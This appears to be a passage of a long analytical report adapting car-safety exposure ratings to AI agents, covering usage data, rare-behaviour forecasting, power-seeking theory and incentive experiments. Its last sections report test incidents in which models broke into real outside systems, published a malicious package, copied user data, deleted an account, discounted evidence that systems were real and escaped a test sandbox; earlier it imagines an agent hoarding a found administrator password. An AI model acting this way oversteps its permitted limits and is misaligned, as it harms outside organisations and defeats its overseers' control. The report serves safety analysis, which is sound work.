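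The severity scale fits a wrong dose reasonably well, but it was made for injuries. If the agent instead published every patient's records, nobody would be physically hurt, so the severity would be S0 and the event would need no ASIL. The scale also has no class above S3. Although ISO 26262 lets analysts consider a combination of injuries, a wrong dose for one patient and a faulty template that changes the doses of 5,000 patients would both be S3. Developers have begun to write their own scales. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates deleting rows from a production database 7 out of 10 for harm.

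### One user or the whole service?

ISO 26262 requires analysts to estimate exposure without considering how many vehicles have the item. They must assume that every vehicle has it, and a note in the standard rules out the argument that exposure is lower because only some do. The rule makes sense because the owner of a car with a dangerous optional extra is no safer when fewer other cars have it.

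The rule also prevents analysts from raising the exposure class just because a fleet is large. The standard gives no separate reason for this, but the class describes the situations that one vehicle encounters, and those stay the same if the manufacturer sells ten times as many cars. A larger fleet has more accidents in total, but it also provides more driving.

How often a situation arises can differ enormously between one user of an AI service and the whole fleet. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million interactions, someone who has ten interactions a day would meet it about once in 2,700 years. Rated by frequency, that is E1, which combined with S3 and C3 gives ASIL A. ISO 26262 allows QM for such an event if it requires several unlikely situations to coincide and the combination is rarer than E1. Its example is a car that has crashed and is lying partly in water with its high-voltage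 system exposed.

A situation that arises once in 10 million interactions would come up 100 times a day on a service that handles a billion interactions a day. ChatGPT users were sending more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, according to Thoughtful Technologist, so a situation that arises once in 10 million messages would have come up about every six minutes. ChatGPT now has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

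Whether to use the rate per user or the total across all users depends on the harm. With wrong answers about a medicine, each user runs the same small risk however many others use the service. The rate per user is therefore a fair way to compare the service with a leaflet or a telephone helpline, although the provider still has to expect 36,500 cases a year. With instructions for a biological weapon, one person obtaining them may be enough, and most of the possible victims have never used the service. An analyst then needs the chance that it happens at least once among all users, and the car industry's rule would leave out most of that risk.

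### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 random queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a situation that arises once in 10 million queries. Good–Turing estimation can indicate what share of use involves types of situation the test missed, but not whether the model would behave dangerously in them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast that behaviour without listing the missed situations.

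Their method relies on the fact that a model can respond differently to the same query each time. It might refuse a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call this 1 in 10,000 chance the query's "elicitation probability". Measuring these probabilities reveals more than counting passes and failures, because two queries can both pass a single test even though one is a thousand times more likely to fail the next.

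They then estimate how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume a form called Gumbel and convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If the assumption holds, high scores follow an approximately straight line:

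ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here, about one in n queries should reach the score ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

The table shows an example with invented figures. When the number of queries increases from 100 to 1,000, the highest probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

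| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

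Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), although many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute error was under 2 percentage points. The method did better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a high threshold that none, or almost none, had reached in the test. Its typical error there was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands.

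In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little computation, but it is a narrower measure than the probability of a useful answer. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries per substance, they sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

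The total risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, a million queries will produce about ten on average. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour that no user is trying to provoke. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behaviour in open-ended tasks.

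The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but lacked the resources to check. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as those in the test. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release as the test set, and hope that past use will be representative for many kinds of risk. But they note that attackers adjust their queries to a model's responses and that people may use a more capable model in new settings. Forecasts based on logs therefore become less reliable as future use departs from past use.

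### How quickly does use change?

Exposure to AI agents has risen within months, whereas exposure on the road changes slowly. Axios reported that, at organisations outside OpenAI, the share of active users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17 per cent by June 2026. If an analyst applied the duration scale to the share of users, exposure would have risen from E2 to E4 in ten months.

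Uses relevant to the trial entry are growing too. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026), whose figures exclude Codex, lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer plans. If the share of sessions with write access to hospital records doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the trial entry's exposure rating would rise from E2 to E3 and its ASIL from B to C.

Usage data is currently published too slowly for analysts to re-rate every situation whenever a developer releases a new model. The Economic Index that Anthropic (2026) published in January described use in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Re-rating only at releases would also miss changes between them. For example, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest 0.1 per cent of these turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over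 45 in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed.

Seasonal peaks are another reason to sample continuously. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If they normally made up 0.5 per cent of use, a two-day peak of that size would raise their share to 4 per cent but barely change the yearly average. A developer who wants to know how many tax errors could occur at once needs to know the peak share. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts in real time to catch such changes.

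### Use that is missing from the records

A company's logs cover only the traffic that reaches it. People can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it on their own computers without the developer receiving any record. Anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to choose such a model, so the unrecorded use is probably more dangerous than the use developers can see.

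Developers also remove some of their traffic before analysing it. OpenAI's *Data download* describes a sample that excludes people who opted out of model training, people who report being under 18, deleted conversations and all content from banned accounts. There are good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions, but removing banned accounts also removes much of the misuse. If one message in 1,000 broke the rules and banned accounts sent 90 per cent of those messages, the sample would show roughly one in 10,000. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) notes that the estimates of how long Codex works on a task cover only individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their queries.

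Anthropic's tool drops any group of tool calls that is too small or comes from too few customers. This protects privacy, but a catalogue of hazards especially needs rare and severe situations. If only two hospitals let an agent change their records, that situation might not appear. In the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic also withheld or altered some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of categories and conversations in each study.

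Even complete records of traffic would not have given the 0.5 per cent in the trial entry. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests from a customer's agent into sessions. It can do so for Claude Code, and reports a study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people. But that tool is mainly for programming. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a customer's agent is working in a live system or a test. It believes that many of the apparent data thefts among its riskiest groups of tool calls were security exercises. The hospital, or the company that sells it the agent, is better placed to know.

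### Topic labels and hazards

Usage studies usually label conversations by subject or task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions of research use, which found that data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions. For a hazard analysis, the label "data analysis" is about as uninformative as "driving", because it would cover both a student plotting bird counts and a company calculating a safe drug dose.

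A useful label would record what the agent can change, who relies on the result, whether anyone checks it and whether the action can be undone. Anthropic's study of tool calls estimates some of these separately, but a hazard depends on which of them occur together. If 27 per cent of calls have no person involved and 0.8 per cent are irreversible, about 0.2 per cent are both, provided the two are independent. The true figure could range from zero, if a person is involved in every irreversible call, to 0.8 per cent, if no one is involved in any of them. Independence is doubtful, because people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones.

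One group of calls in the study, in which agents retrieve and display patients' medical records, resembles the trial entry. Its average risk score is 4.4 out of 10. Anthropic treats its scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements, so nobody can convert 4.4 into a severity class. Displaying a record is also less dangerous than changing one.

The labels can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude traffic, because people in WildChat use AI more casually.

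When a category is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose a classifier finds all the sessions with write access to hospital records, 0.5 per cent of the total, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would report a share of about 1.5 per cent, two-thirds of it mistaken, and the trial entry would rise from E2 to E3. A hospital could avoid this error by counting the changes the agent's account makes in the hospital's records system, where it can also check whether each change was correct.

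## How does the rating change when an agent selects or creates its situations?

A hospital can accurately count how often an agent has write access across all sessions. To rate the hazard of a wrong drug dose, however, an analyst needs to know how often the agent has write access in the sessions where it is faulty. For a headlight or a brake, the two corresponding figures are the same, but for an agent they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

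### The assumption behind the formula

An exposure rating relies on a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(F) × P(S) × P(H | F, S)

Here F means that a session contains the fault, S that it includes the dangerous situation, and H that harm follows. The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the chance of harm when both the fault and the situation are present. The middle factor, P(S), is exposure.

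The product is correct only if F and S are independent, which means that the fault makes the situation neither more nor less likely. A broken headlight meets this condition because it does not make the nights longer. An agent's fault can change what the agent does next, and then the formula has to be

P(harm) = P(F) × P(S | F, π) × P(H | F, S)

Here π is the agent's policy, and P(S | F, π) is the share of faulty sessions that include the dangerous situation when the agent follows that policy. The other two factors can also depend on the policy, but the formula omits π from them because only exposure matters here.

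Exposure can depend on an agent's policy without depending on the fault being rated. An automated car whose policy favours motorways encounters more trucks whether or not it has a fault, so P(S) has to be replaced by P(S | π), the probability of situation S given policy π. If a fault in the route planner sends the car onto motorways even more often, P(S | π) is still too low for rating that fault.

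An example calculation in an annex to ISO 21448 already makes exposure conditional on a hazardous behaviour occurring. It divides an acceptable rate of harm by three conditional probabilities to find how often the behaviour can be allowed to occur. One is the probability that, when the behaviour occurs, the system is in a scenario where the behaviour can do harm. The annex assumes that engineers know these probabilities from field data. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that engineers need to validate them for each system or justify treating them as independent of the system.

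### Selection, creation and conditional behaviour

An agent selects its situation when it picks among tasks, tools or routes that already exist. Suppose a hospital's agent can look up a patient's allergies in either a read-only copy of the records or the live system, and that it has this choice in 8 per cent of sessions. If it uses the live system in one in sixteen of those sessions, its exposure to the live system is 0.5 per cent, which is E2. A fault that makes it always choose the live system raises exposure to 8 per cent, or E3. Selection can't raise exposure further, because the live system is unavailable in the other 92 per cent of sessions.

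This ceiling disappears when an agent creates situations, which it does by obtaining new access, starting other agents or altering its surroundings. It might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and save it where later sessions will read it. Suppose this happens in one session in 1,000 and the password remains valid. The chance that the agent has administrator access is then 0.1 per cent in the first session, about 10 per cent in the hundredth and 63 per cent in the thousandth. The policy is the same throughout, but exposure rises from E2 to E4, so no single class in a catalogue would stay correct. If an agent with write access starts ten helpers and passes on its access, one exposed session also becomes eleven.

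In conditional behaviour, a fault appears only under certain conditions, and the agent need not change its situation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

An average error rate can hide such a fault. Suppose a hospital agent gets 5 per cent of children's doses wrong and every adult's dose right. In a general hospital where children account for 2 per cent of entries, one entry in 1,000 is wrong, compared with one in 20 in a children's hospital. An analyst at the general hospital would rate exposure to "entering a child's dose" at 2 per cent, or E3. But every wrong entry concerns a child, so P(S | F, π) is 100 per cent, or E4.

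Cars can have the same problem. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of a car following a truck with plates of ice lying on it. The car does not increase its distance because its sensors have difficulty detecting the load. However rare trucks are, this fault occurs only when one is ahead. The paper therefore proposes multiplying four probabilities for each way harm could arise: the chance of the triggering condition, then of the hazardous behaviour, the hazardous event and the harm, each given everything before it. Adding the results for all known combinations gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, provided the list is complete.

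### The hospital-records agent, rated again

The trial entry for the hospital-records agent used an assumed base rate of write access, 0.5 per cent of sessions, whether or not the agent is faulty. That gave E2 and, with S3 and C3, ASIL B. Suppose instead that a faulty agent seeks write access and gets it in half of its sessions. That is 100 times the base rate, so exposure becomes E4, the three ratings add up to 10 and the result is ASIL D.

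This is right only if the fault that leads to the wrong dose is connected with the search for access. The two could share a cause. If training has made an agent too eager to finish its tasks, it might both work around a missing permission and guess a dose instead of asking a pharmacist. But if the agent just confuses two similar drug names, it has no more access than usual and the original E2 still applies. Two faults in the same agent can therefore have different exposure ratings for the same situation.

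The opposite case is an agent that declines access it does not need. The table compares the cases, again with invented figures. In the hospital-only product, people would otherwise give the agent write access in 60 per cent of sessions.

| Product and behaviour | Write access in faulty sessions | Exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General product, access independent of the fault | 0.5% | E2 | B |
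| General product, faulty agent seeks access | 50% | E4 | D |
| General product, agent declines four in five offers | 0.1% | E2 | B |
| Hospital-only product, agent accepts every offer | 60% | E4 | D |
| Hospital-only product, agent declines nine in ten offers | 6% | E3 | C |

In the general product, declining access cuts the risk to a fifth without changing the rating, because the duration scale has no figure for anything below E2. In the hospital-only product, it lowers the level from D to C. But the agent must also decline access when it is faulty. If the fault lies in its judgement of what it needs, it may stop declining access when that matters, and the lower rating would rest on the kind of circular argument that Warg and colleagues warn about for cars.

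The change from 0.5 to 50 per cent would barely show in ordinary usage records. Suppose one session in 1,000 is faulty. In a million sessions, 1,000 are faulty, and 500 of those have write access. At the usual rate, 4,995 of the other 999,000 sessions also have it. The total is 5,495, or 0.55 per cent, which is still E2. The change is much clearer in the fault rate among sessions with write access, which is 500 in 5,495, or about one in eleven, compared with one in 1,000 overall. The hospital could discover this by checking the entries made in its records system, but a developer who counts only how often agents have access would miss it.

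The correction also changes how much testing the agent needs. Suppose the hospital tolerates one injured patient per 10 million sessions, and a faulty session with write access injures someone 20 per cent of the time. If exposure is 0.5 per cent, the fault can occur in at most one session in 10,000. If exposure is 50 per cent, the limit is one session in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets the limit, testers would then need about 3 million fault-free sessions instead of 30,000.

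### When a release changes the data

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called "performative prediction". Releasing a model can change what people do, so that the data it then receives differ from the data it learned from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its release then shifts the data.

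*Performative Prediction* (2023) represents the shift by a "distribution map", D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with adjustable parameters θ. A catalogue for conventional cars in effect assumes that this map is constant. The paper measures how far a map is from constant using a definition by Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework. A map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a certain amount changes the distribution by at most ε times that amount.

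Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a "performatively stable" model, one that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. Roughly, the data must not change too much in response to the model. A table of exposure classes would be stable in this sense if it were still correct after developers released the agent they designed with it.

A simple example shows what this would and would not achieve. Suppose a developer retrains an agent every month on its own logs. Users' tasks require write access in 0.4 per cent of sessions, and each percentage point of access in one month's logs adds ε percentage points the next month because the agent imitates its earlier behaviour. If pₜ is the exposure in month t, then

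pₜ₊₁ = 0.4% + ε pₜ

For any ε below 1, exposure settles at 0.4% / (1 − ε). With ε = 0.2, that is 0.5 per cent (E2). With ε = 0.95, it is 8 per cent (E3), sixteen times as high. Both values are stable, so a catalogue based on last month's logs would eventually be accurate. If ε is 1 or more, exposure keeps rising until every session has access.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition that the data react weakly. It proves that an algorithm converges to performative stability under any distribution map if it learns continuously and its average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Developers could then hope for consistent estimates even for a system that strongly affects its surroundings, though the stable level of exposure could still be high.

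*Performative Prediction* also points out that its distribution map is "stateless": deploying the same model again always gives the same distribution. The agent that saves a password violates this assumption, because its hundredth session differs from its first even though the model has not changed. The framework therefore fits agents that select their situations better than agents that create them.

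An exposure rating can change how often the situation it rates occurs. If a hospital sees an E2 rating and relaxes its approval process, agents will get write access more often. If it sees an E4 rating and removes write access, the situation becomes rare and the rating is soon out of date. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

### Incentives that depend on the training method

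An algorithm's behaviour can change its own inputs, an effect called auto-induced distributional shift. This may happen by accident, but training can also favour systems that shift their inputs to their own advantage. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when training does this. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its readers or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

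Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would. They built very simple environments to test which training methods reveal an incentive.

In one of them, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

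| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth a full point more. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to optimise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

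With a standard training method, the learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards and the instruction to ignore the future had not changed. Learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting higher rewards, so the method copied them.

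Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, had the same problem without a population of learners, so selection between learners was not the only cause. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it mostly saw cooperation together with the reward for having cooperated before.

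A hospital agent could have a similar incentive to save a password that makes later sessions faster. Even if developers train it to consider only the current session, they may compare several versions after a month and keep the fastest. That comparison would favour a version that saves passwords.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both what readers liked and which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, and caused less at lower accuracy. Testing a weak system can therefore fail to reveal an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

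"Context swapping" is meant to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from each investment. It brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to the level of standard training, though with ten learners and very frequent copying, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in the news simulation.

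These systems are tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built the news environment so that recommendations would shift the audience, so the experiments cannot show how often a commercial agent would behave this way. They do show that two systems with the same reward and surroundings can reach different situations because developers trained them differently. An analyst therefore cannot work out an agent's exposure from a description of its task.

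### Do most goals lead to the same situations?

If some situations were useful for almost any goal, an analyst who didn't know an agent's policy could still expect the agent to reach them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about when this is so. The theorems use Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count.

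Their basic quantity closely resembles exposure. A policy's "visit distribution" records how often it reaches each state:

f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other. Multiplying f by 1 − γ turns the counts into shares that add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, early and late steps count equally, and the result is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state, which is exposure by duration.

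Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent can expect from then on, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A state in which the agent is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

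The theorems state that if one choice's lasting outcomes contain a copy of another's, the first choice is optimal for at least as many reward functions. Turner and colleagues count these functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Shutdown is a single state that an agent cannot leave, so an agent that maximises its average reward would usually avoid it.

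Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten states, nine of which require write access. If all ten have different rewards, a state with write access is the best one in 90 per cent of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. This figure is a share of reward functions, not of sessions, so it is not an exposure. It would equal the probability that an optimal agent seeks access only if every shuffle were equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffles are more likely than others.

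The theorems also assume that the policy is optimal, the number of states is finite, and the agent can fully observe its state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality assumption and requires only "retargetability", which means that changing the settings of a decision-making process can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to set A corresponds to n different settings that lead to set B, with no overlap between these groups of n, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

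Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to illustrate how an algorithm's ability to explore affects whether changing its rewards can redirect it. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its rewards for collecting items can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will get a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, so swapping the two rewards changes where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to redirect, and therefore more likely to seek power under most settings. They describe extending this to advanced agents in the real world as speculation.

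### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. One objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the ten-state example, replacing the one state without write access with 91 harmless ones would reduce the share of shuffles that favour access from 90 to 9 per cent.

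Thorstad argues that if agents really behaved that way, developers could prevent the danger by giving them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This is the splitting problem again, except that dividing an outcome into more states makes it look more attractive instead of rarer.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling rewards tells us little about an actual agent. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates more shuffles that favour crime, but it does not make this person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training may make some reward functions far more likely than others. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different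 reward settings would train different goals into an agent, which would give the shuffles some practical meaning, but they offer this as speculation too.

Another objection is that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money helps with many goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would disempower humanity, and the theorems about keeping options open fall far short of establishing it. Exposure ratings depend on a much weaker claim, since an agent that seeks only write access to one hospital's records can move a rating from E2 to E4.

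*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that agents with different goals would seek power. It concedes that many options cannot be ranked by power, and that the idea predicts nothing in those cases. For instance, write access to the pharmacy's system and write access to the payroll allow different things, and neither includes the other. It is easier to rank having a permission against not having it, because an agent can leave a permission unused. According to the paper, the idea should be most predictive when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which is far from the usual decision about a tool. An analyst can therefore use the theorems to help choose which permissions to examine, but not to obtain a value for P(S | F, π).

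### Aims, reach and too many E4 ratings

Saying that a faulty agent "seeks" access may overstate how purposeful current agents are. Thorstad notes that artificial agents may not be well described as having goals and optimising them. Turner and Tadepalli likewise mention an argument that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. If agents lack stable goals, theorems about goals are a poor guide to their behaviour.

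The formula for policy-dependent exposure does not require the agent to have aims, however. P(S | F, π) is a frequency, and it can be high because of a habit or a correlation in the training data. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each policy was a single adjustable number, too simple to contain a plan, but population-based training still changed the states the policies reached. Unstable aims mainly make exposure harder to measure, because a value of 50 per cent on one set of tasks may not apply to another set or to the same tasks with different instructions.

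Asking a model what it would do can't replace measuring what it does. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that such systems would follow a badly worded goal literally, but it doesn't show how often an agent would use a password it came across during a long task.

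An agent's surroundings also limit its exposure, so an analyst can set an upper limit without knowing the agent's policy. If an agent can reach a hospital's records in only 2 per cent of sessions, and faults are no more common in those sessions than in others, exposure cannot exceed 2 per cent, which is E3 and gives at most ASIL C. The limit holds only if the analyst has correctly judged what the agent can reach. A saved password or a more capable model can make that judgement wrong, just as a better explorer can leave the first room, where DQN stayed because it could not find the way out.

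Where nobody can establish such a limit, the cautious choice is to rate every situation the agent might bring about as E4. Hazardous events can still receive different ratings because their severity and controllability vary. Excluding zero ratings, there are nine combinations of severity and controllability at E4. One gives ASIL D, two give C, three give B, two give A and one gives QM.

ISO 21448 omits exposure from its initial evaluation of risk, which depends only on whether severity and controllability are zero. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* describes this as a possible step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticises ISO 21448 for giving no general reason for the omission.

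If exposure is always rated E4, the overall rating loses the most information for the most serious events, because every event with S3 and C3 becomes ASIL D. A records system that the agent can open in most sessions then gets the same rating as one it could reach only by getting past several independent barriers, so the rating no longer helps engineers decide which to protect first.

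## What have incidents and experiments shown about agents outside their intended setting?

An analyst who does not want to rate every situation E4 has to find out how far agents go when their surroundings allow it. In 2026, several AI developers got some evidence of this by accident, when models being tested acted on real companies' systems.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, analyses four such cases. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The testers assumed the network was a closed simulation and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were in scope. Each run involved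 about 10 to 34 hours of active work, without the misuse filters that Anthropic's released models have.

| Model | What it did | Evidence it discounted | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Many signs of the real internet, including protection against automated sign-ups | The most worrying case |
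| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Genuine security certificates | Biased reading of the evidence, but some concern about real effects |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | It accepted that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it | Reckless, because it did not check whether it had permission |
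| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It rarely considered that the system might be unrelated | Less serious, on a preliminary assessment |

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the three cases known by then as closer to an operational failure in the test set-up than to a failure of the models. It said the models seemed to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

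The new verdict rests partly on an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model often ignored it. Still, the original model described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases, so it could recognise the evidence but usually didn't during the task.

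### The open connection and the decision to carry on

These incidents combine a human error with the model's own conduct. Let C be an unintended connection to the internet and A an action against an outside system. If A cannot happen without C, then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C, π)

The people who set up the test determine P(C), and in these four cases it did not depend on the model, just as the weather does not depend on the car. Only the second factor depends on the model's policy.

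Anthropic's later simulations give an idea of how much the second factor varies between models. The company set tasks that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. An automated auditor was set up to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. All four rates would be classed as E4 on the duration scale of ISO 26262, although the highest is nearly seven times the lowest.

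Small changes in the instructions also affected whether a model carried on. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The research model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no such option. It tried to abort, but another configuration error prevented this, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. The testers bear more of the responsibility in that case.

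The research model stopped by itself in the original run, but this is weak evidence that its exposure had a natural limit. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If every further block of ten actions offered an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have a 57 per cent chance of still going after 100 actions and a 10 per cent chance after 400. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

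The models also differed in what changed their behaviour. Opus 4.7 took further action against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, and evidence that the company was genuine barely changed this rate. A notice prohibiting access cut it to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An analyst who had measured P(A | C, π) for one model could not assume the same value for another model, or for the same model given a clearer notice.

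An incident at OpenAI shows where the formula fails. According to Anthropic's July account, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models created this connection themselves rather than using one that had been left open, so P(C) depended on their policy too.

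### The cases at Google and Meta

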